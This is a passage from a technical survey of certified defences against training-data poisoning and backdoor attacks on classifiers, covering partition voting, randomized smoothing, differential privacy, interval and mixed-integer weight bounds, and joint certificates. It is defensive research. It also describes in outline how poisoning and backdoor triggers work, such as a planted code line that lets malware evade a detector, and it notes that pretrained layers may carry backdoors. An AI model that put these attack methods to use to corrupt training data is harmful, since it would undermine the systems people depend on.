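The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change labels but not images. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, SS-DPA, first learns image features from the whole training set without using the labels. Each of the $k$ models then learns only from the labels in its own group. The groups depend only on the images, so a flipped label still affects just one model.

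On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 models, the median certificate is 392 flipped labels, and clean accuracy is 89.02%. The median is 645 flips on MNIST with 3,000 models and 176 on GTSRB with 400. With only 50 models on CIFAR-10, it is 25, the maximum that 50 votes allow. Good features therefore let a model learn from very few labels, and the main limit on the certificate is how many models the user can train.

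This guarantee fits a company that takes images from a trusted camera and pays outsiders to label them. It doesn't help if the images themselves come from outsiders.

### Getting more from each vote

DPA assumes that every poisoned sample does the maximum damage. Wang and colleagues improve on this with Finite Aggregation, which splits the data into $kd$ small buckets and copies each into the training sets of $d$ models. Each of the $kd$ models is still trained on about $1/k$ of the data, so clean accuracy stays about the same.

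A poisoned sample can affect only the $d$ models that use its bucket, and some of those may already vote for the wrong class. If $s_c$ and $s_{c'}$ are the shares of these $d$ models that vote for the winner and for a rival, the sample can reduce the lead, as a share of all votes, by at most

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + s_c - s_{c'}\right).$$

In DPA the corresponding reduction is always $2/k$. If $d$ is 2 and a bucket's two models vote "cat" and "dog", a poisoned sample in that bucket can cause only half that reduction. The attacker will choose the worst buckets, so the certificate adds up the largest possible reductions.

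*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the models that vote for neither of the two leading classes. It holds a second round between those two classes, in which each model votes for the one it scores higher.

Suppose 50 models give 20 votes to "cat", 14 to "dog", 8 to "frog" and the rest to other classes, and "cat" loses ties. In an ordinary vote, three poisoned samples can defeat "cat" by switching three votes to "dog", which ties the count at 17. In a run-off between "cat" and "dog", the remaining 16 models might split 12 to 4 for "cat", which then wins 32 to 18. Overturning that result would take seven poisoned samples.

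However, the attacker could also try to keep "cat" out of the second round. Moving six votes from "cat" to "frog" would give all three classes 14 votes, and "cat" would lose the tie. The certificate has to cover every way of changing the result, including replacing "dog" with a stronger opponent. If "cat" would beat every other class by at least as much as it beats "dog", the attacker needs six poisoned samples, twice as many as before.

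The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, for a given number of insertions or deletions. MNIST uses $k = 1{,}200$ and the other data sets use $k = 50$. "Boosted DPA" trains 16 models on each group with different random seeds and averages their scores before the vote.

| Method | Models trained | CIFAR-10, 10 samples | CIFAR-10, 20 samples | GTSRB, 15 samples | MNIST, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
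| DPA | $k$ | 46.44 | 19.36 | 64.14 | 77.12 |
| Finite Aggregation | 16$k$ | 48.85 | 19.90 | 63.77 | 78.91 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 16$k$ | 51.18 | 22.08 | 65.47 | 80.26 |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 16$k$ | 52.71 | 27.47 | 70.63 | 81.75 |

The run-off requires no extra training and helps most against large budgets. On its own, it raises DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST and 3.14 on CIFAR-10. It slightly lowers clean accuracy because it also counts models that are unsure about the image. Finite Aggregation takes much longer to train. With $k = 250$ on CIFAR-10, it took 47.3 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 3 hours for DPA with a run-off.

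Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation. The largest gains come on CIFAR-10, where boosted DPA certifies 47.61% of images against 20 poisoned samples with 32 models per group, but only 27.47% with 16. On GTSRB, the same increase in models adds at most 0.41 points at any attack budget they tested. It is hard to explain how a few more random seeds could add 20 points, so the 16-model results are a safer guide.

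Other voting methods train each model on a random sample of the data. Their guarantees are probabilistic, and Wang and colleagues report that they certify fewer CIFAR-10 images than DPA does. Against 10 poisoned samples, for example, these methods certified less than 40% of images, while DPA certified over 46%.

There may not be much left to gain from better voting rules. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $m$ clean samples to classify an image correctly, the number of poisoned samples any defence can tolerate in a training set of $N$ is at most roughly proportional to $N/m$. The paper shows that, if this is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided their models learn from as few samples as possible. The SS-DPA results are consistent with this, since better features raised the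 certificates far more than better voting did.

Voting certificates can also cover backdoors, in which a trigger in the test image activates the attack. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this requires assuming that the trigger would not affect a model trained on clean data.

### Noise on the training set

Randomized smoothing can protect training data much as it protects an image. Elan Rosenfeld and three co-authors (2020) applied it to flipped labels. Their smoothed classifier is equivalent to one built by flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability, training a classifier on the result, and taking a vote over all possible noisy label sets.

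The certificate follows from the same worst-case argument as for Gaussian noise. Suppose there are two classes, the noise flips each label with probability 0.3, and training on 90% of the noisy label sets gives a model that predicts "cat". The attacker flips two labels before the noise is added.

| Noisy values of the two labels | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Most harmful "cat" share before | The same share after |
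|---|---|---|---|---|
| both match the originals | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| one matches | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| neither matches | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In the worst case, the "cat" results are concentrated where the attack reduces the probability most. Their share then falls to exactly 50%, so there is no certificate for two flips. For one flip, the same calculation gives a share of at least 77%, which is enough for a certificate.

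Certifying many label flips takes an almost unanimous vote. If the noise flips labels with probability 0.4, a certificate for 175 flips needs a vote share above 99.99999%. Sampling could never establish a share that high in practice, and each vote would require training another classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid both problems by using linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the vote with a formula. These classifiers can use features that a neural network learned from the unlabelled images.

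Levine and Feizi report that this method's median certificate on CIFAR-10 is 175 flipped labels, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. On MNIST, its median certificate is below 200 flips, with clean accuracy under 60%. The difference is even greater when the task is only to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. On that task, Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificates go up to 2,000 flips out of 13,007 labels, with certified accuracy below 70%, while a specialized version of SS-DPA certifies 95.5% of test images against 5,952 flips.

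Adding Gaussian noise to the training images is much less effective. Weber and colleagues tried this in 2020, and Levine and Feizi point out that the certified radius covers the total ℓ2 length of the changes across all training images. On the same task with 1s and 7s, the largest radius was 2, which an attacker would reach by turning four pixels from black to white anywhere in the training set. Each classifier in the vote also has to train on a noisy copy of all the data.

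### Guarantees from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a training program's output can reveal about any one sample, so it also limits how much one poisoned sample can change that output. In its simplest form, it guarantees that replacing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the privacy parameter. Training programs usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each sample's effect on the weights and adding noise to every training step.

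Replacing $n$ samples changes a probability by at most a factor of $e^{n\gamma}$. Suppose that, over the randomness in training, 90% of the resulting models label an image "cat". After poisoning, the other classes together can have at most

$$0.1 \times e^{n\gamma}$$

of the vote. This stays below one half for up to 16 replaced samples if $\gamma = 0.1$, but for only one if $\gamma = 1$.

The calculation covers any kind of poisoned sample and any network. But the guarantee concerns the probability of an answer over many possible training runs, and a user who trains one model sees the result of only one run. To certify a majority vote, the user would have to train enough models to estimate that vote. A small $\gamma$ also requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

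### Putting a box around the weights

Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) certifies a single model and needs no vote. It applies interval bounds to the training process. Every weight has a lower and an upper bound that hold for any poisoned data set within the budget. Training starts with known weights, and each step updates the bounds:

1. Calculate a range for every sample's gradient that holds for all weights within the current bounds.
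2. Combine these into a range for the average gradient, allowing for the worst $n$ changes to the samples.
3. Move the lower and upper bound of each weight by the largest amounts this range allows.

After training, the program certifies a prediction if, over all the possible weights, the winner's lowest score is above every other class's highest.

Step 2 depends on the budget. For deletions, the program finds the $n$ samples whose removal would change the average most. For substitutions, training must clip every gradient to a fixed range, because a substituted sample could have a gradient of any size. In both cases the program picks the worst samples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all the weights.

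A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how the bounds develop. It predicts $\theta x$ and is trained on four samples, all with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The loss for each sample is $(\theta x - y)^2/2$, so its gradient is $\theta - y$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, and each step subtracts half of the average gradient over all four samples from $\theta$. The attacker may set one label to any value from −1 to 1.

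At the first step, each clean sample has a gradient of −1, and the poisoned one has a gradient between −1 and 1. The average lies between −1 and −0.5, so the exact range of $\theta$ after this step is 0.25 to 0.5.

At the second step, the clean gradients range from −0.75 to −0.5 and the poisoned one from −0.75 to 1.5, so the average lies between −0.75 and 0. Subtracting half of this average from $\theta$ gives a new range of 0.25 to 0.875. But the true value after two steps is $0.75\,\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average label. Since $\bar y$ lies between 0.5 and 1, the true range is only 0.375 to 0.75.

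| Step | True range of $\theta$ | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.438 to 0.875 | 0.063 to 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 to 1.00 | −13.4 to 14.9 |

The error arises because $\theta$ appears twice in the update, $\theta - 0.5(\theta - \bar y)$. The two terms partly cancel, so each step halves the effect of the old weight. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences as independent and combines a low $\theta$ with the gradient for a high one. Each step therefore multiplies the width of the old range by 1.5 instead of 0.5, before adding the effect of the poisoned label. After ten steps the bounds are useless, even though training has almost converged.

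### Few steps and large batches

AGT therefore works best with short training runs. Large batches also help, because a fixed number of poisoned samples is then a smaller part of each average. These are Sosnin and colleagues' main poisoning experiments:

| Task | What they trained | Length of training | Poisoning considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, about 650 parameters | one pass, about 200 steps with batches of 10,000 | up to all 10,000 samples in a batch, within small bounds |
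| MNIST | linear model on 32 features, about 330 parameters | 3 steps with all 60,000 images | flipped labels |
| Retinal scans | last dense layer of a small convolutional network | two passes with batches of 6,000 | up to 10% of each batch |
| Steering angle of a car | dense layers of PilotNet, a small driving network | two passes with batches of 10,000 | for example, labels of 3% of each batch, changed by up to 0.01 |

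In the electricity task, the error bounds were still informative when the attacker could alter every sample slightly. They were looser for wider or deeper networks and for higher learning rates.

For the retinal scans, the team first trained a network to recognize normal and abnormal images, leaving out one rare disease. They then added that disease in a second round of training, in which half of each batch was possibly poisoned images. With 600 wrong labels per batch, a fifth of the batch's new images, certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before the second round. Beyond that point, the certificate can't rule out that the new data made the network worse. When the attacker could change the images instead of the labels, certified accuracy fell to the same level with about 500 images and changes slightly above 0.02.

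On MNIST, AGT certified more images than Rosenfeld and colleagues' method when few labels were flipped. DPA did better than AGT at every number of flipped labels tested. But AGT calculated its bounds in seconds, while Sosnin and colleagues estimate that training DPA's 3,000 models took about 20 hours. Levine and Feizi's own timings imply about 8 hours for the label-flipping version, not counting time spent on the features. In general, AGT less than doubles training time. It better suits someone who needs to keep an existing model and a short fine-tuning run, while DPA better suits someone who can train a whole ensemble.

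The certificates assume fixed starting weights, a fixed order of the samples and fixed training settings. They limit the number of poisoned samples in each batch, but an attacker could put all the poisoned samples in the same batch. A certificate for 600 poisoned samples per batch therefore guarantees protection against only 600 in the whole training set.

AGT's bounds can also reduce the noise needed for differential privacy. If a prediction is guaranteed to stay the same when many training samples are replaced, it reveals little about any one sample. In three tests, models with noise reduced this way kept nearly their full accuracy at privacy parameters up to ten times smaller than the standard method allowed.

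### Following several steps at once

Bounds that track how the weights depend on the data are much tighter than intervals. A mixed-integer program can describe training exactly. It is a list of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 that records whether the attacker has changed a given sample. A general-purpose solver looks for the smallest and largest values that each weight can take.

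Sosnin and colleagues tested this on half-moons, a standard toy data set, using 128 points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a classifier with 10 parameters for 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label. The table shows the widths of the bounds, summed over all the weights.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact equations, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
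| Exact equations, three steps at a time | 79.0 | 15 hours |
| Exact equations, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Most of the improvement comes from solving the steps together. When the solver handles one step at a time, it passes on only a range for each weight and loses the relationships between the weights. In this example, the solver also finished the whole problem faster than the three-step pieces, many of which probably hit their one-hour limits.

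Because only one label could be flipped, the team could check the calculated range for each weight by retraining the model on each of the 128 possible flips. For every weight, some flip reached each end of the range.

MIBP-Cert, which Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz published in 2024, also uses mixed-integer programs but solves a separate one for each training step. Its threat model is an attacker who can alter every training sample within a limit. Its bounds are tighter than plain intervals, but the half-moons results suggest that they are much less precise than those from a single program for the whole training run.

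### Exact certificates for very small models

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues encoded the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test in one mixed-integer program. In the example with one weight, this would give the true range of 0.375 to 0.75 after two steps, because the program requires both steps to use the same poisoned label. The method is sound and complete: given enough time, it finds the worst attack within the budget and proves that no other is worse.

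Each poisoned data set the solver finds gives a lower bound on the worst damage an attacker can do, and its relaxed version of the equations gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, they give the exact worst-case damage. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

To find strong attacks sooner, a second program swaps a few poisoned samples for clean ones, retrains many small models at once on a graphics card, and passes any better attack to the solver. Tighter bounds on the model's scores speed up the proof but hardly help find attacks.

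All the models in the experiments have a single linear layer, and the solver had one hour per problem.

| Data set | Training samples | Test samples | Input features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two flower species | 80 | 20 | 4 | 8 samples replaced |
| Half-moons | 100 | 40 | 9, calculated from 2 | various numbers of flipped labels |
| Diabetes, predicting disease progression | 320 | 89 | 10 | 50 labels changed by up to 0.5 |

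In the diabetes task, the attacker tried to keep the training loss as high as possible. The worst attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

On half-moons, the solver proved it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. For six or more, it ran out of time but still gave a valid limit on the damage. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and each additional flip multiplies the number of combinations.

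The earlier incomplete methods, including AGT and MIBP-Cert, had a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments. Their original evaluations used larger data sets, in which each poisoned sample has less influence.

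## Why training-time certificates lag behind inference-time ones

On CIFAR-10, interval-trained networks certify 65% of images against pixel changes of 2/255, and voting certifies 50% against nine inserted or deleted training samples. These percentages aren't comparable, because a pixel radius can't be converted into a number of samples. The gap shows in the models and data that each kind of certificate has reached, the work it takes, and how far it departs from ordinary training. Clean accuracy can also be compared directly, since it involves no attacker.

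| Certificate | Parameters | Hardest data | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Computation | Change to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time, smoothing | 857 million | ImageNet | 86.6% | 10,000 runs per image | none, if a denoiser goes in front |
| Inference-time, interval training | 17 million | ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 | 79.2% | seconds to minutes per image | a different loss |
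| Inference-time, Lipschitz network | 2 billion | ImageNet | 92.7% | one run per image | new layers and optimizer |
| Training-time, voting (DPA) | about 1 million per model | CIFAR-10, GTSRB | 70.2% | 50 runs per image | 50 models instead of one |
| Training-time, AGT | about 650, or the last layers of a small network | retinal scans, road video | none reported | less than twice the training time | few steps, large batches |
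| Training-time, exact | about 10 | 320 diabetes patients | none reported | up to an hour per problem | none |

The gap is widest for a single model. AGT and interval training use the same interval arithmetic, but CNN7 has about 26,000 times as many parameters as the largest network trained from start to finish on suspect data in AGT's main experiments. One advantage of AGT is that it bounds the weights once and can then check every later prediction quickly.

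### Every weight becomes an unknown

In inference-time verification, the weights are fixed, so each affine layer multiplies uncertain inputs by known numbers. When training data may be poisoned, the weights are uncertain too, and each layer multiplies two uncertain quantities.

In a chain of ten layers with one neuron each and known positive weights, an input that may vary by 10% in either direction lets the output vary by 10% too. If every weight may also vary by 10%, the output can be anywhere from 31% to 285% of its normal value. Uncertain weights also make linear relaxation harder, because the product of two unknowns is not linear and needs its own approximation. Sosnin and colleagues adapted CROWN to uncertain weights, which takes about four times its usual computation.

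Exact methods also have to solve a much larger optimization problem to certify training than to certify inference. A mixed-integer program needs one binary variable for each uncertain ReLU to verify a trained network on one input. To model training, it needs one for each ReLU, for every sample in the batch, at every step. For AGT's household electricity network, with 50 neurons, 200 steps and batches of 10,000, that makes 100 million variables instead of 50.

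But unknown weights can't be the whole explanation. The exact experiments on half-moons used a model with a single linear layer and let the attacker change only labels, so the layer never multiplied two unknowns. The solver still failed to finish within an hour with six or more flipped labels. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the solver's relaxed equations, which become looser as the attacker's budget grows.

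### Errors that build up during training

In the one-weight example from the previous section, interval bounds were useless after ten steps. Levine and Feizi train their CIFAR-10 models for 200 epochs in batches of 128, which would take about 78,000 steps on the full data set.

The growth comes from the bounds rather than from training. In the half-moons example from Sosnin and colleagues, the exact bounds had a total width of 15.3 and the interval bounds 339.7.

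At inference time, CROWN is a useful compromise between fast, loose intervals and slow, exact search, but the same experiment suggests that a compromise is harder to find for training. A linear program covering all 14 steps took 157 seconds, compared with 54 minutes for the exact solution, but its bounds had a total width of 207.7. Keeping the products exact while letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values still gave a width of 201.9. Almost all the benefit of solving the steps together depended on restricting those variables to yes or no, which is the part that scales worst. The experiment used one model with ten parameters, so a better relaxation may well exist.

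### One random seed

AGT and the exact method assume fixed starting weights, sample order and settings. Sosnin and colleagues say that relaxing these assumptions is possible but would require more computation and loosen the bounds.

The fixed seed explains little of the gap between training-time and inference-time certificates. An inference-time certificate also covers just one set of weights, and anyone deploying a single model needs a guarantee only for the training run that produced it. Knowing the seed doesn't help an attacker defeat the certificate. DPA also fixes its seeds, and it works with much larger networks.

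Fixed settings are harder to achieve in practice because developers usually try several learning rates and training lengths and keep the ones that work best on the data they have. If those data are poisoned, the attacker can influence the choice, and a certificate for the final run doesn't account for that. Choosing the settings on a small trusted data set would avoid the problem.

### Training for the certificate

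Inference-time certificates improved greatly once researchers trained networks to be easy to verify. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) is still closer to the stage before that change, because it takes a training procedure as given and bounds how far poisoning could move the weights.

A direct counterpart would train the network to keep its own weight bounds narrow, but this is awkward because the width of the final bounds depends on the whole training run that the loss is supposed to guide. AGT's users can instead tighten the bounds with larger batches, fewer epochs or a lower learning rate, though these choices may make the model less accurate.

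The closer equivalent for voting is to choose models that learn from less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* reports a test in which the main change to DPA was stronger data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. On CIFAR-10, the new models matched the old ones' accuracy with half as much data, so the defender could train twice as many. At a similar certified accuracy, DPA then tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

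### The lethal dose

Voting avoids all of these difficulties because it doesn't require bounds on the model's weights. It also takes no more computation than training a single model for the same number of epochs, since each sample goes to only one model. But the user has to store and run every model, and each one learns from only a small part of the data.

The lethal dose conjecture implies that no defence can avoid this loss entirely. Take one test image, and let $m$ be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learning method classifies it correctly with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The conjecture states that, whatever method a defender uses on $N$ samples, an attacker can reduce its accuracy on that image to random guessing by inserting and deleting an average of at most

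$$\text{constant} \times \frac{N}{m}$$

samples. The attacker must know what clean data look like. The intuition is that if $N/m$ of the samples are poisoned, a random selection of $m$ samples contains one poisoned sample on average.

DPA's tolerance has the same form. If each model trains on $m$ samples, and the correct class leads the runner-up by a share $\Delta$ of the votes, DPA tolerates about

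$$\frac{\Delta}{2} \times \frac{N}{m}$$

poisoned samples. For CIFAR-10 with 50 models, $N/m$ is 50, so a lead of 36 percentage points gives nine samples, DPA's median certificate.

The paper proves the conjecture in three simplified settings. In the first, the learner already has perfect features that sort the images into $k$ groups, and it needs roughly $k$ samples to learn which label belongs to which group. An attacker can pick another class at random and swap its label with "cat" throughout the data, which changes about $2N/k$ labels. The result looks exactly like clean data from a world where the two labels are exchanged, so no learner can detect the swap. In the second setting, the labels follow no pattern and the learner has to memorize them. In the third, each class has an isotropic Gaussian distribution.

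Nearest-neighbour classifiers, an apparent counterexample, tolerated far more poisoning than Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) when low clean accuracy was acceptable, but DPA was similarly robust when its models used the same hand-designed image features. The classifiers' advantage came from a more data-efficient learner rather than a better way of combining votes.

The conjecture remains unproved in general, and it has an unknown constant, so we can't use it to tell how close nine samples is to the true limit for CIFAR-10. It also lets the attacker prepare a new poisoned data set for each test image. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overestimate the effect of attacks on overall accuracy, since one poisoned data set might not affect many images at once.

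If the conjecture is right, better proofs alone can't close the whole gap. Inference-time certificates have more room to improve, because images from different classes are usually much further apart than the certified radius.

### Starting from pretrained features

A user can take a pretrained network, freeze every layer except the last, and train that layer on suspect data. Only the last layer's weights are then uncertain, and a short training run is often enough. If the attacker can change only labels, the frozen part can be any size, because the program computes each image's features once and then treats them as fixed.

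This narrows the gap considerably. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA's median certificate covers 392 flipped labels, while ordinary DPA's covers nine samples. Part of the difference arises because SS-DPA assumes a weaker attacker, who can change labels but not images. SS-DPA's certificate may still have room to improve, since the label swap described above would require changing 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels.

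Pretraining helps less if the attacker can also alter images, because the frozen layers may amplify a small change. Sosnin and colleagues therefore pretrained their retinal-scan network to resist such changes. Altering less than a tenth of each batch still cancelled the certified benefit of the new data.

All of these certificates assume that the attacker had no influence on the frozen layers. This is justified for SS-DPA, which learns its features from images it already assumes are clean. The retinal experiment treats the three disease and healthy classes used for pretraining as trusted. A user who downloads a model trained on scraped web data can't safely make this assumption, and Carlini et al. argued in 2024 that poisoning web-scale data sets is practical. If the frozen layers contain a backdoor, every model in a vote inherits it, yet the vote can still be certified against poisoning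 in the new data.

### Attacks on both the data and the input

Backdoors are the hardest case because the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. For example, an attacker might add an unusual line of code to harmless programs in a malware detector's training set. The detector learns to associate that line with harmless software, and the attacker then adds it to malware. A training-time certificate doesn't cover this attack because it assumes a clean test input. An inference-time certificate allows for changes to the input, but it applies to the weights as trained, which are already poisoned.

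*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) tested each kind of defence alone. It used EMBER, a malware collection with 600,000 training programs, and an attack that poisoned 0.1% of them and changed three of the 2,351 features. The attack got 67% of malware past an undefended network, 34% past DPA and 7% past a network trained with CROWN-IBP, but the CROWN-IBP network declined to answer in most cases. Uncertified defences do not solve the problem either. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against backdoors whose poisoned samples look normal.

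A joint certificate proves that the prediction stays the same for every allowed training set combined with every allowed trigger. It includes an inference-time certificate (no poisoned samples) and a poisoning certificate (no trigger) as special cases, so it can't be stronger than either.

### Adding noise to both

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing could in theory provide joint certificates, but found that existing methods had limited effect. *RAB* (Weber and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to every training image and to the test image, trains many models on different noisy copies, and takes a vote. Its certificate uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as ordinary smoothing does.

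*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) added random selection. It trains each model on a small random bag of samples and randomly changes some features in the bag and in the test input. Most poisoned samples stay out of any one model's bag. If 0.5% of the training set is poisoned, a bag of 100 samples contains no poisoned samples 61% of the time.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent on two-class tasks. The attacker may change one feature, such as a pixel value, in the test input and in each poisoned sample. In the first task, the label also counts as a feature.

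| Task | Method | Clean accuracy | Trigger only | With poisoning | With more poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | Wang and colleagues | 98 | 36 | 0 (0.5% of samples) | 0 (1%) |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | BagFlip | 97 | 81 | 60 (0.5%) | 0 (1%) |
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | RAB | 100 | 74.4 | 0 (1.5%) | 0 (3%) |
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | BagFlip | 99.5 | 98.0 | 95.8 (1.5%) | 91.9 (3%) |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or bird | RAB | 73.3 | 0 | 0 (0.1%) | 0 (0.2%) |
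| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or bird | BagFlip | 71.7 | 41.0 | 34.6 (0.1%) | 29.2 (0.2%) |

The first comparison is uneven because Wang and colleagues' method used only 100 training images. On full MNIST, it would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory.

BagFlip is a clear advance, but poisoning 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 task's training data means changing only 20 images. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, or on EMBER, its certificates cover almost no poisoning because those models can't tolerate enough noise. BagFlip also trains 1,000 networks, which took 16 hours on MNIST, and has to retrain them after a fixed number of predictions to keep its probabilistic guarantee.

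### Adding an inference-time certificate to each vote

PECAN avoids the noise. It splits the data among many models, as DPA does, and then runs an inference-time verifier on each model to check whether a trigger could change its vote. Let $n_c$ be the number of certified votes for the winner, $n_r$ the number for a rival, and $n_u$ the number of votes without a certificate. A trigger might move all the uncertified votes to the rival, so the prediction survives

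$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - n_r - n_u}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions if the winner also wins ties. With 120 certified votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 60 uncertified votes, that is 15 samples.

Zhang and colleagues choose the rival class by its total votes, which can make the certificate too large when there are more than two classes. Suppose 60 of 100 models have certified votes for "cat", 19 have certified votes for "frog", and 21 vote "dog" without a certificate. With "dog" as the rival, the formula gives a limit of 19 poisoned samples. But a trigger could move the 21 uncertified votes to "frog", and 11 poisoned samples could then put "frog" ahead by 51 to 49. Choosing the rival with the most certified votes gives the correct limit of 10.

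They also tested PECAN against real attacks. Attack success is the share of test inputs whose classification the trigger changed from right to wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Task and trigger | Undefended, clean accuracy | Undefended, attack success | PECAN, clean accuracy | PECAN, attack success | PECAN, correct despite trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or bird, 8 × 8 patch | 89.7 | 95.5 | 69.6 | 0.9 | 22.9 |
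| MNIST, 4 × 4 patches | 92.6 | 84.9 | 74.9 | 0.5 | 80.9 |
| EMBER, three features | 98.4 | 67.2 | 42.4 | 2.2 | 29.5 |

The attacks rarely succeed, mainly because PECAN abstains when it can't certify an answer. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer every time on EMBER, attack success rose to 25.5%, only slightly below the 28.7% of the best uncertified defence they tested. On MNIST, they chose a setting that turned off the check for triggers, so PECAN's results are identical to DPA's.

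PECAN's certificates are deterministic but small. Even a unanimous, fully certified vote of 50 models protects against at most 12 altered images out of CIFAR-10's 50,000, and in those experiments the trigger could change only one feature. Verification also has to run on every model, and certifying one Tiny ImageNet picture with α,β-CROWN and 100 residual networks took 42 minutes.

### Joint certificates from weight bounds

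AGT can also give a joint certificate, by passing a range of test images through the range of possible weights. Sosnin and colleagues tried this in 2025 on the retinal scans, using the same limit $\epsilon$ for the poisoned images and the trigger. With no poisoned images, an $\epsilon$ of 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two brightness steps. The inference-time half of the certificate therefore failed even without poisoning, although the network had robust pretraining. The exact method from 2026 could include triggers as extra variables, but Sosnin and colleagues describe this extension without testing it.

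*CBD* (2023) instead looks for backdoors after training. It guarantees detection of backdoors that meet certain conditions, using a small set of clean samples instead of the training data. It works best on strong triggers that survive noise, while certified training defences work best against weak attacks with few poisoned samples. *CBD* expresses the hope that the two kinds of defence will eventually cover every attack between them.

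Even that would cover only triggers that fit the certificate's definition of a small change. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that certification does not stop semantic or physical backdoors, whose triggers are ordinary features of a scene. For example, researchers have built a backdoor that makes a lane detection system misread road markings when a traffic cone is in view. Adding a cone to a photograph moves it far outside any small ball around the original.
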